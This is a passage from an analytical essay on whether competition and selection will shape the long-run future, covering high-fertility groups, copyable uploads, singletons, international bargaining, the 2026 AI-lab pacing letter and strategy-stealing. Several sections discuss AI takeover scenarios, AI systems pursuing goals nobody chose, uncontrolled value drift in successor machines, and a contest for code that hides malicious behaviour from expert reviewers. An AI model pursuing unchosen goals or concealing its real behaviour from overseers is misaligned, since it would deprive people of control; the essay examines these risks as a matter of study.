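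Collins and Page acknowledge that new ways of life could keep fertility low. They describe a 2014 model by Martin Kolk and colleagues in which people copy a low-fertility lifestyle from others, and fertility recovers as the descendants of those who resisted it become more numerous. If new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing quickly enough, fertility never recovers. Collins and Page reply that people may become resistant to whole classes of lifestyle, so each new one would have to differ from earlier ones to keep fertility low. Whether cultural change can offset selection for higher fertility for thousands of years is an open question that one century of data cannot settle.

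### Birth rates and retention

Even a group that keeps having large families can shrink, as Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues showed in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022). Suppose that women in the group have *F* daughters on average, that a share *p* of them keep the group's way of life, and that nobody joins from outside. The group shrinks if

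*p* · *F* < 1.

If women in a group have six children each, half of them daughters, and 85 per cent of the children stay, the group multiplies by 2.55 every generation. With three children per woman and 60 per cent staying, it shrinks by 10 per cent each generation and loses about two-thirds of its members after ten. To avoid shrinking, a group with three children per woman needs to keep two-thirds of them, while a group with six needs to keep only one-third. A society can therefore block a high-fertility group without any law against it, by offering a life that enough of the group's children prefer.

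People who join from outside can offset some departures. In one of Arenberg and colleagues' examples, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, and 80 per cent of these daughters keep the high-fertility way of life. Other women have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom adopt it. The whole population then shrinks by about 1.3 per cent per generation, but it would grow if 82 per cent of the high-fertility women's daughters kept their mothers' way of life. The example shows that inherited differences in family size do not guarantee growth, but it gives no reason to think that decline is more likely than growth.

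Their evidence about actual birth rates is more persuasive. They found that the number of children women had by age 30 fell in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries between women born in the early 1950s and those born in the late 1980s. It also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women they studied, divided by region, religion, education, and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women still have more children than non-religious women, but completed family size fell by about 20 per cent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who described themselves as religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

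All of these are broad categories whose members mix freely with outsiders. Darwin's argument requires only one group whose birth rate stays high and whose children remain members, and the best candidates are much smaller and more separate from the rest of society.

### The Amish and the Haredim

The Amish are a Protestant group in North America who restrict their use of modern technology. According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*, they numbered about 421,200 in June 2026, and at least 85 per cent of their children join the church as adults. Stone and Anderson found a rate of just over six children per woman in two databases. If generations are 27 years apart, these figures imply that the population doubles every 20 years, which is also the college's estimate.

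Growth may have slowed recently. The college's figures imply growth of 3.1 per cent a year since 2017, which would double the population in 22 years, but only 2.5 per cent in the latest year, which would double it in 28. A single year's estimate is not very reliable, but fertility has long been falling in at least one large community. Greksa (2021), in *Population Growth and Fertility Patterns in an Old Order Amish Settlement*, reports that fertility in the Geauga settlement in Ohio fell by about 1.7 children per woman between 1924 and 2014. The settlement still grew by 3 per cent a year from 1993 to 2014.

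The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are a much larger share of their country. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, count 1.31 million in Israel, or 12.9 per cent of the population, while Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, count 1.45 million. Cahaner and Malach report that Haredi fertility fell from 7.5 to 6.5 children per woman over about two decades. Regev and Miletzky put the current rate at 6.2, the lowest in 40 years, and attribute the recent decline to the cost of living and women's growing role in paid work.

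Regev and Miletzky estimate that 13.5 per cent of young Haredim leave, while 1.5 per cent of other young Jews join. Together, these moves slow the Haredi population's growth only slightly, from 3.85 to 3.45 per cent a year. The Israel Democracy Institute found that women leave almost as often as men but at a later age, so a count of young leavers probably misses some women.

Israel's statistics bureau had projected that Haredim would make up 32 per cent of the population by 2065. Regev and Miletzky now expect 18 to 23 per cent, depending on how many children Haredi women have. Their lowest projection assumes five children per woman, which would still more than double the group every generation. If 13.5 per cent keep leaving and nobody joins, the group would shrink only if fertility fell below about 2.3 children per woman.

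If every group in Israel kept growing at its present rate, Haredim would become a majority in the 2140s, but the country would then have over 140 million people, compared with about 10 million today. At least some of these rates would have to change well before then. High birth rates can fall even when a religious group stays separate, as the Hutterites, who are related to the Amish, have done. Bostrom cites research from 1953 that found nine children per Hutterite woman, but their birth rate has since fallen substantially.

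A growing group can also lose the conditions that let it grow. The Amish depend on a much larger society for customers, hospitals and defence. Cahaner and Malach report that only 54 per cent of Haredi men have jobs, and that the number in full-time religious study rose by 83 per cent between 2013 and 2023, probably because state support increased. Taxpayers can support such a life more easily for a small minority than for a majority. The advantage of either way of life may therefore shrink as its share of the population grows.

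Laws can affect retention too. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, usually at about 14. The parents feared that high school would draw their children away from the community. A country that required more schooling might keep such groups smaller without limiting births, but it would restrict their religious freedom. Retention may also rise on its own. If the people most inclined to leave do so, and this inclination runs in families, the children of those who remain will be more likely to stay.

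### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson expects groups like the Amish and the Haredim to replace today's dominant culture within a few centuries. He argues in *Our Big Oops* that natural selection no longer keeps that culture adapted to its circumstances. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine or disease soon eliminated those whose customs seriously harmed them. Circumstances also changed slowly, so customs had time to adapt.

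Hanson thinks all of this has reversed. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years, activists deliberately change inherited norms, and educated elites everywhere share a single culture. Cultures also rarely die, so selection among them works mainly through differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect. Harmful norms can therefore accumulate, which Hanson calls cultural drift. He considers falling fertility the clearest example and suspects that drift also explains excessive spending on education and medicine.

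The interviewer in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* objects that practices also spread by copying. A company's finance department may have more in common with other companies' finance departments than with its own engineers. Hanson replies that his argument covers only practices that individuals or small groups cannot change on their own. One of his examples is the sale of human organs, which only Iran permits. Other countries could learn from Iran's experience, but nobody elsewhere can legally try a different system.

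This reply works for laws but less well for fertility, since a couple in Paris can have six children without breaking any rule. Hanson would have to show that shared norms prevent most people from making that choice. Expectations about long education, careers and the attention each child needs make large families harder, but people may also prefer smaller ones.

Hanson's arithmetic is sound if growth continues. If the Amish keep doubling every 20 years, they would reach the world's present population in about 285 years, or in about 400 at last year's slower rate. He compares this with Christianity's growth in the Roman Empire, which he says took three centuries at a similar pace. But he thinks that high-fertility groups, once rich and secure, would also form large, uniform cultures and begin to drift. On this view, neither the block on high fertility nor their dominance would be permanent.

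It is not obvious who should regard this as a problem. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that selection normally replaces poorly adapted cultures with better adapted ones. Hanson's worries, such as the loss of liberal values, matter only to people who already hold those values. His partial answer is that anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs a culture that produces them. A long decline in innovation could also harm people in every culture. But an adaptive way of life is not necessarily good, and an adaptive culture might discard whatever its founders wanted to preserve.

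### Minds that can be copied

Human groups grow slowly because pregnancy and childhood take years. Bostrom points out that uploads would have neither limit and could double their numbers in days or less. If one upload and all its copies each copied themselves once a week, they would outnumber today's human population in 33 weeks, given enough computers. A government that guaranteed each of them a minimum income would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew.

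Settling space would only postpone the shortage. Even if a civilisation expanded in every direction at the speed of light, the volume it reached would grow only as the cube of time. Doubling the time since departure would multiply that volume by eight, but a population that had grown a million-fold in the first half of that time would grow another million-fold in the second. Exponential growth at any constant rate, however slow, eventually overtakes cubic growth.

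Even ordinary human growth would soon exceed the available space. If the Amish kept doubling every 20 years for 1,000 years, there would be about 5 × 10²⁰ of them. At the density of stars near the Sun, a sphere with a radius of 1,000 light years contains roughly 17 million stars, so each star would have to support about 28 trillion people.

Growth must therefore stop, either because people or institutions limit it or because resources run out. Bostrom expects that without social limits on copying, average income would fall until most uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves often. High-fertility human groups grow more slowly when some of their children leave, as children of Amish parents can do by choosing not to join the church when they grow up. Departures would probably slow the growth of uploads less, because an exact copy of an upload that wants to multiply starts with the same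 wish.

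## Does controlling selection require a world government?

A country could limit how often uploads copy themselves, but the limit would apply only within its borders. Uploads elsewhere would keep multiplying, and the country would have to compete with them. Bostrom generalizes this problem, arguing that only a worldwide authority could control what competition rewards, though he defines such an authority very broadly.

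### Selection among states

Bostrom first asks whether individuals could protect eudaemonic agents from tireless competitors through the market, since people who value art and friendship can spend their own money on them. He doubts it, partly because stronger competitors might bend the law in their own favour or seize these people's property. Some of these people, or their descendants, might also stop valuing art and friendship, and the losses would add up unless as many people changed in the other direction. Even if a million people all want a life with art and friendship to exist in the distant future, each has too little influence on the outcome to pay for it, so they all spend their money on other things.

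A state can solve these problems at home by taxing the more competitive way of life and subsidising the other. But unless this policy happens to maximise output, the state will grow more slowly than states without it, and selection among states will replace selection among individuals. If a state with a tenth of world output grows 1 percentage point a year more slowly than the others, its share falls to 1 per cent in about 240 years. In an upload economy where the gap was 1 point a week, the same decline would take less than five years.

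Bostrom points out that leaders who foresee the decline may cut back the protected activities at once. Competition can therefore change a society before any rival overtakes it.

It is also not enough for most of the world to adopt the policy. If states with 99 per cent of world output adopt it and one state with the remaining 1 per cent refuses, the same growth gap of 1 percentage point a year will bring that state to half of world output after about 460 years. The others can prevent this only by making it comply or cancelling its advantage, which requires some kind of worldwide enforcement.

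Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton has no outside competitors, so accepting lower output would not put it at a selective disadvantage. It would still have to prevent challenges from within, perhaps with the same kinds of taxes and subsidies.

Bostrom also considers what would happen if nobody built a singleton and the two kinds of agent fought over resources. Ecology gives reason to expect the less efficient kind to die out, but unlike plants, these agents could form alliances. If technology let them commit themselves permanently, rival alliances would compete for uncommitted members, and some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side in return for guaranteed security. The winning alliance would then be a singleton anyway, after a destructive and dangerous war.

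### What counts as a singleton?

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) says that a singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise went almost unnoticed. Bostrom's earlier paper also counts a stable alliance of leading powers. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

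A singleton doesn't need a central organisation. Bostrom describes a moral code that requires its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Suppose that following the code lowers an agent's growth by 1 percentage point, while preferential treatment adds 3 points multiplied by the share of agents who follow it. Once more than a third of agents follow the code, even those who dislike it grow faster by adopting it. The code's followers, like the moralists in Boyd and Richerson's model, must be able to tell who is breaking the rules.

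Bostrom would also count as a singleton a world in which all advanced cultures had come to share the same basic values. This definition is so broad that any arrangement that controlled evolution worldwide would probably qualify, which makes it almost true by definition that controlling evolution requires a singleton. The argument more informatively implies that neither a well-governed country nor a bloc of like-minded countries could protect a less competitive way of life indefinitely if the rest of the world were free to compete with it.

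Blocking a single strategy may take much less than a singleton. Countries can agree to ban one chemical without giving anyone control over their taxes or territory. Bostrom's argument is about controlling the direction of evolution as a whole, which would require a way to deal with each new strategy as it appeared.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi argues that humanity could avert an evolutionary future through a world government, strong multilateral coordination or strong defensive advantage. Any one of the three might be enough. The first two overlap with Bostrom's singleton, but defensive advantage does not, because it would let many independent powers survive without agreeing on anything.

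Assadi adapts Max Weber's definition of a state to define a world government as a body with a monopoly on legitimate violence throughout human civilisation, including any settlements in space. It could forbid practices that give their users a military or economic advantage. Countries might create one by gradually giving power to international bodies, which today mostly lack the means to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can offer or withhold help with civilian nuclear power, but it cannot use force.

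Conquest is the other route. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 to about 15 per cent. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take the United States or China from about 15 per cent to 95. But several countries might speed up at almost the same time, and wealth may not be enough to conquer a country with nuclear weapons.

Past trends give little guidance about whether a world government will form. Political units have grown from bands of foragers to states of more than a billion people, and Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually emerge. He expects better surveillance and lie detection to help, while wider use of cryptography could make some kinds of singleton harder to establish. Assadi replies to such extrapolations that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and he warns against considering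 only existing institutions. Someone in AD 600 wondering whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought of Persia and Byzantium, and would have missed the rise of Islam.

### Fishing spots and refrigerants

Hardin assumed that only a government could save a shared resource from overuse. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had done so without one. Assadi describes her example of Alanya in Turkey, where fishers in the 1970s limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots, far enough apart that they didn't interfere with one another. The fishers drew lots for a starting spot and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. Enforcement was easy because anyone who fished out of turn took someone else's spot, and that person had a reason to object.

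Countries have sometimes coordinated on a much larger scale. Assadi's example is the campaign against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs and to restrict trade in them with countries outside the treaty. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

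Both cases were relatively easy. Manufacturers developed affordable substitutes for CFCs, so countries gave up little by banning them, and air samples revealed the cheating. An upload might gain a great deal by copying itself in secret, and the copying would leave no trace in the atmosphere and would not be obvious to others in the way that taking someone's fishing spot is.

The line between coordination and government is blurred. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when the Articles of Confederation gave its central government very little power. A similar confederation of the whole world could be classed as either coordination between states or a world government.

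### Why states miss bargains that would benefit both

Agreements to hold back a strategy can fail even when they would benefit every party. Assadi bases his account of these failures on *Rationalist explanations for war*, in which Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders ever fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree on the likely result without fighting.

Fearon gives the example of two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both prefer any division that gives them more than that. In general, if state A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *c*_A and *c*_B, as fractions of the prize, both prefer any peaceful division that gives A a share between

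*p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B.

This assumes that states don't enjoy gambling and can divide whatever is in dispute. Some disputes, such as who will inherit a throne, seem to allow no compromise. Fearon thinks that states could usually find one through payments or concessions on other issues, and Powell (2006) argues that when a dispute seems indivisible, the real problem is that states cannot commit themselves to a deal.

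Secrecy can prevent a bargain. If both states are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. Talking may not correct such errors, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength and so neither has much reason to believe the other. Fearon illustrates this with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 per cent if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't convince Russia by announcing how good its army was, and explaining its plan of attack might have ruined the plan.

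Even states that agree about their relative strength may be unable to trust each other's promises. Suppose two states divide $100 a year for ten years. A war would cost each side $100 in total, and the winner would take everything from then on. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning now but only 20 per cent from next year. War now is worth $600 to it (70 per cent of $1,000, minus the $100 cost). If it waits, it will receive at most $100 this year. War next year will be worth only $80 to it, so it will then accept as little as $80 for the remaining nine years.

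The declining state therefore attacks, although a promise of $700 over the ten years would have left both sides better off than war. The rising state cannot make that promise credible, because it will be able to demand better terms next year. Fearon argues that a declining state starts a preventive war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack.

The problem is worse when the thing in dispute is a source of power. Fearon cites Finland's refusal in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A superior strategy is also a source of power, since a state that secretly breaks a ban on it may become strong enough to resist punishment. Members of a treaty banning such a strategy must therefore be able to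 detect cheating while they are still strong enough to respond.

### Can technology make promises binding?

Assadi thinks technology might reduce both problems. The United States might want to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack, but in confirming this, inspectors could also learn how to destroy those forces. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a claim without revealing anything else, might one day let a state release only the facts a negotiation requires.

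States could also pay a deposit that they would lose if they broke an agreement. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues to enforce climate treaties this way. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he gives a partial precedent. After Iran's 1979 revolution, Iran and the United States used Iranian assets frozen in American banks to settle thousands of legal claims, and he recalls that they resolved more than 90 per cent of them. But a deposit deters cheating only if it is larger than the gain, and no state could deposit enough to outweigh the prospect of ruling the world.

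A more speculative proposal is for rivals to jointly build machines that would enforce their agreement. Assadi doubts that either side could be sure what it had helped to build. The Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write code that looked harmless to expert readers but did something malicious. The 2015 task was to write a program for checking that objects were real nuclear warheads before a country received credit for dismantling them. The winner's program passed objects with very little nuclear material, so a country could have dismantled fakes and kept its warheads. Programming languages that allow mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour would make malicious code harder to hide, but people can still misunderstand what a proof covers.

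Assadi is not convinced by writers who expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by reading one another's code and rewriting their own so that they have to keep their promises. If such systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about one another from their code than we learn about a person from a brain scan.

Coordination would also become easier if people came to want the same things. Assadi notes that many political disputes concern facts, such as how a tax affects employment, and may fade as knowledge improves. People might also converge on the same moral views, by discovering moral truths or by reflecting carefully on what they already value. Greater wealth could help, because a second billion dollars adds much less to a person's life than the first and so is less worth fighting for. But this last argument depends on human psychology. Competition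 would favour agents whose appetite for resources never weakened, so it could remove the contentment the argument relies on.

### The attempt to pace AI

AI companies are now trying to solve a coordination problem of this kind. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The text, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face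 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus that AI development may soon need to slow, but that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its competitors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training. It might also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. None had become law by 4 December. An American law would not bind developers abroad, so it would need an international counterpart. The British government plans to seek an international agreement on human control of AI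 when it leads the G20 in 2027.

Companies that agree to hold back a dangerous strategy without a law requiring it may violate antitrust law, which protects customers by stopping rivals from agreeing to compete less. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks.

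### Defensive advantage

States that could not harm one another would have much less need to agree. Assadi gives the example of the Andamanese, foragers on islands in the Indian Ocean. For a long time, the farmers who displaced foragers elsewhere lacked the ships to reach the most remote islands, so the Andamanese could keep a way of life that would have lost in open competition.

The sea stopped protecting the islanders when ships improved. Britain established a permanent colony on the islands in 1858, and disease and violence killed most of the people who lived near it. The Sentinelese still live as foragers on one small island, but their protection now comes largely from an institution, the Indian government, which forbids outsiders to land. Their safety therefore depends on the goodwill of a far more powerful society.

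Nuclear weapons may provide a modern version of this protection. Assadi estimates that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul make an attack very unattractive. In the Hear This Idea interview, he imagines states that each own a bomb capable of destroying the world, so none dares to interfere with the others. He admits that "defensive" is an odd word for such a bomb. The important condition is that people can protect their resources without the need for protection dictating how they use them. A state that had to devote most of its output to staying safe would not meet it.

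Defensive advantage reduces the need for treaties and also makes them easier to keep. In Fearon's example of dividing $100, suppose whoever attacks first has a 60 per cent chance of winning instead of 50. Each state will then keep the peace only if it gets at least $40, so the range of stable divisions narrows. At 75 per cent each needs $55, so no division is stable. If attackers win only 40 per cent of the time, $20 is enough for each.

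But secure borders do not stop every kind of competition. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi considers a case where violence is impossible and whoever first claims a star keeps it forever. Those most obsessed with claiming stars might still end up with most of them. Competition can also continue inside a well-defended state, which would still need laws to control it. And its people might leave if they preferred life elsewhere, as some children of Amish and Haredi parents do.

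### A lower bound

Assadi argues that an evolutionary future would be unavoidable if none of the three conditions held. Write *G* for world government, *C* for strong multilateral coordination and *D* for strong defensive advantage. Then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no *G*) × P(no *C*, given no *G*) × P(no *D*, given no *G* and no *C*).

Assadi gives no numbers. Someone who puts each probability at 0.7 gets 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might form and then choose not to restrain competition, or try and fail. For the bound to fall below 5 per cent with three equal probabilities, each would have to be about 0.37 or less. Being 95 per cent sure of a world government would also be enough. His main point is that nobody can dismiss the possibility without some confident belief of this kind.

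The figures are conditional on humanity surviving and uncontrolled AI not taking over first. If there is a 10 per cent chance that either condition fails, Assadi's adjustment lowers the bound from 0.34 to about 0.31.

The second and third probabilities are conditional because the same causes may affect several conditions. If the world stays divided because conquest is too difficult, defensive advantage is more likely. Lowering the last probability from 0.7 to 0.4 for this reason reduces the bound to about 0.20. If the world stays divided because governments cannot trust one another, strong coordination is also unlikely. Raising the second probability to 0.9 while keeping the others at 0.7 gives a bound of about 0.44.

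### Are there only three ways out?

The bound holds only if there is no other way to avoid an evolutionary future. One possibility is luck, since competition might favour the future that people would have chosen. Bostrom allows for this when he says that a singleton is necessary only if undirected competition would end badly. By Assadi's definition, a lucky outcome would not be an evolutionary future, even if none of his three conditions held. A 20 per cent chance of such luck would lower the bound from 0.34 to about 0.27.

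In the Hear This Idea interview, however, he says he is more concerned with whether anyone is able to choose the outcome than with whether it deserves to be chosen. With that emphasis, a good outcome reached by luck is not an exception, and the three conditions come much closer to covering every case. But the bound is then weaker evidence of how bad the future is likely to be, because a future that nobody was able to choose could still be good.

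A dominant power might also suppress a strategy abroad without governing the world. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, then used its navy, treaties and threats to try to stop other countries' slave trading. Its patrols off West Africa captured about 1,600 vessels, but the Atlantic slave trade continued until the 1860s. Britain had no worldwide monopoly on force, and many of the countries it pressed were unwilling partners, so the case fits none of Assadi's conditions neatly. It is not a promising model for a permanent block, because the enforcer bears a burden that its rivals avoid, which can weaken it over time.

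People with other values could also copy the winning strategy and so keep their values through the competition. Assadi treats this as a route to defensive advantage, since they would have to compete until they were safe and only then could live as they wished.

Finally, rapid innovation might keep interrupting selection before it finishes. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi doubts that this can last forever. The laws of nature are fixed, so for most tasks there is probably a best method, and progress should slow as people approach it. Constant invention would then only delay an evolutionary future. It would also protect people unreliably in the meantime, because any new invention could give a much larger advantage to the strategy they most wanted to avoid.

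## Could people with other values copy the winning strategy?

If people who value art and friendship could expand, trade and fight exactly as well as rivals who value only expansion, selection would favour neither side, and no institution would have to hold the rivals back. People can try to match their rivals by strategy-stealing, which means copying a rival's competitive methods while keeping their own final goals. They compete as hard as anyone until they are secure, and only then use their gains for the things they care about.

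### Compete now, spend later

Tomasik discusses two versions of this idea. The researcher Carl Shulman applied it to space settlement in 2012, and Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, made a more general case in *Why might the future be good?* (2013).

Christiano disputes the common belief that evolution favours selfishness. He thinks it favours patience. Anyone who cares about the distant future, whatever their motive, has reason to survive, gather resources and resist attack. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people would not start by making people happy if that let a rival fill it with copies of himself. Suppose two investors each start with $1 million and earn 5 per cent a year. One spends two-fifths of the return each year, and the other reinvests everything. After 200 years the second investor has about 98 per cent of their combined wealth, whether the money is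 meant for hospitals or palaces.

Christiano gives two reasons why history does not look much like this. Animals, including people, rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so those that simply wanted food, safety and offspring did best. People also pass on their values unreliably. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation gradually takes on the outlook of the staff it hires. Christiano expects both obstacles to weaken if machines can plan over very long periods and choose what their successors will want.

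Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an empty universe at about the same time. One wants to create happy lives, and the other wants only to spread as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build copies of themselves at each stop. Each probe must already carry an enormous amount of technical knowledge, so an extra instruction to create happy lives once the expansion is over adds almost nothing to its mass. Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow the probes by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year. That is about four days of travel at nearly the speed of light, far less than the random differences between journeys.

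Even a tiny handicap would be decisive if the race went on forever. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so Shulman thought the race would end long before such a small difference mattered.

Tomasik accepts that altruists who plan ahead could survive, but he expects them to remain a minority. Companies and armies also plan strategically, and he doubts that thinking a million years ahead would help anyone displace them. Selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would be as patient as any altruist. He also expects competition to weed out many of the emotions behind today's altruism. A minority might still be enough, since Christiano thinks most of a world's goodness comes from deliberate efforts to make it good, even when those efforts are a small part of what happens there.

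### Ninety-nine groups against one

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from mathematics. In games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a method that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that method. Christiano borrowed the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose that AI systems with goals nobody wanted control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. The humans could divide into 99 equal groups, each gathering resources the way the AI systems do. By symmetry, all 100 parties can expect the same share of the future, so humans can expect 99 per cent of it.

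The groups do not need to know yet what they want, because they need only acquire money, territory and other things that are useful for many purposes. A majority can split up and copy a minority's strategy, but a minority cannot copy a strategy that depends on having most people on its side.

Christiano treats the assumption as a reasonable starting point and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is a failure to control the goals of AI systems. If engineers could build powerful AI systems only with goals that nobody chose, anyone who happened to share those goals could use the systems, and everyone else would have to compete without them.

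Controlling successors must also take few resources. Suppose two populations of software start at equal size and could each grow by 5 per cent a year, but one uses enough resources checking its copies' goals to cut its growth to 4.9 per cent. Its share falls to 28 per cent after 1,000 years and below 1 per cent after 5,000. Skipping the checks would not help if one copy in a thousand then lost the original goals each year, because the number of copies that kept them would grow at about the same reduced rate. A population indifferent to its successors' goals would avoid both losses. Carlsmith lists this indifference to value drift among a rival's possible advantages.

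Shulman, like Bostrom, expected software to avoid nearly all copying errors. But a machine that designs a more capable successor has to change something, and it may not be able to predict how the change will affect the successor's goals.

Some values are also hard to postpone. One reader, replying to Carlsmith's talk, points out that "values" can mean either goals unrelated to survival or the ways of acting by which a group survives and spreads. Someone who wants to build hospitals can save for a thousand years and build them later, but an Amish community could hardly preserve its way of life by giving it up for a thousand years to compete.

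Machines might compete on behalf of people with other values. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children, whom the parents value, don't need to be good at guarding. He thinks biological humans will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost every kind of work, but they could similarly live as they liked while machines earned money and fought wars for them. Carlsmith thinks some values might lose even if this arrangement worked perfectly.

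### Races that everyone would like to stop

Carlsmith argues that people often confuse two problems with competition. The first is that it can leave every competitor worse off, as an arms race does when both countries would prefer smaller arsenals. An agreement can solve this problem in principle, because everyone gains from it. The second is that competition can favour some values over others, and people who hold the favoured values may have nothing to gain from an agreement.

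He thinks that *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, does not separate these problems clearly enough. The essay describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors sacrifice something they value to get ahead. Once they have all done so, nobody is ahead and the thing they valued is gone. Alexander uses Moloch, an ancient god who appears in Allen Ginsberg's poem about the horrors of civilisation, as a symbol of this process.

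Alexander gives the example of fish farmers who pollute the lake they share. Suppose there are 100 farms, a filter costs each one $30 a month, and every farm without a filter lowers each farm's income by $1 a month. Each farm loses $100 a month if nobody uses a filter and $30 if everyone does. But a single farm that removes its filter saves $30 and loses $1, so the filters disappear unless someone enforces their use, which all 100 farmers would vote for.

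Another example concerns rats on an island where food has become scarce. Rats that stop making art have more time to look for food and leave more offspring, so eventually no rat makes art. If all the rats love art and give it up only to survive, they are in the same position as the fish farmers, and a limit on births would benefit them all. But some rats may never have cared about art and want as many descendants as possible. The limit would make these rats worse off, so the others would have to impose it on them.

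Alexander believes that spare resources, physical limits and coordination have limited such traps, and that technology will weaken all three. Carlsmith is more hopeful about coordination, because better technology may help competitors make promises they cannot break. Such promises could help in the lake example, but not with rats that want only descendants.

### Locusts

Carlsmith's main example of a built-in advantage is a "locust-like" value system, held by agents that value growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, for no further purpose. He contrasts them with an imaginary AI that wants to make as many paperclips as it can, a standard example in writing about AI risk. The AI's goal is strange, but it wants resources so that it can make paperclips. If it and a human civilisation were racing to settle the universe, both would lose by burning whole galaxies for a little extra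 speed, so both would welcome an agreement to stop. Locusts would refuse the agreement because they want to burn the galaxies.

Suppose that burning everything along the way raised a civilisation's speed by 1 per cent. Without rivals, it would cover only about 3 per cent more space in the same time, a small gain for destroying almost everything it reached. But it would reach a galaxy 10 billion light years away about 100 million years before a slower rival from the same planet. The rival could match that speed only by burning the galaxies it had hoped to use.

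Shulman thought this dilemma would ease as the universe filled up. Burning a galaxy for speed makes sense only while unclaimed galaxies remain ahead, so a civilisation could match the locusts at first and stop well before it reached the last galaxies. Its losses would depend on how much extra speed a galaxy's resources can provide. Nobody has settled that question of physics, and Carlsmith says he is no expert on it.

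He also concedes that the example is slightly unfair, because he can choose the worst rival from all possible value systems, and the rivals that actually arise may be much less extreme. But selection could still push values toward that extreme. Anyone who comes to value growth for its own sake may compete a little better than someone who values it as a means, so partial locusts could spread long before any complete ones existed.

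Strategy-stealing can greatly shorten the list of things a society would need to block. If locusts were the only values that others could not keep up with, the society could ban them and let everyone else compete freely. Carlsmith says people should examine the other possible exceptions before drawing that conclusion.

### Scruples, frailty and haste

People who refuse to lie, cheat or steal cannot copy a strategy that depends on doing so. People who object to cruelty can copy a strategy that depends on exploitation or tyranny only by causing some of what they wanted to prevent. Carlsmith notes that free societies have competed well over the past hundred years, but considers a century too short to test all possible political systems. Scruples can also help people compete. Tomasik expects cooperation among powerful agents to persist because it helps them succeed, but is unsure whether compassion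 for the powerless will last. Honesty towards a trading partner may therefore survive competition more easily than kindness to animals.

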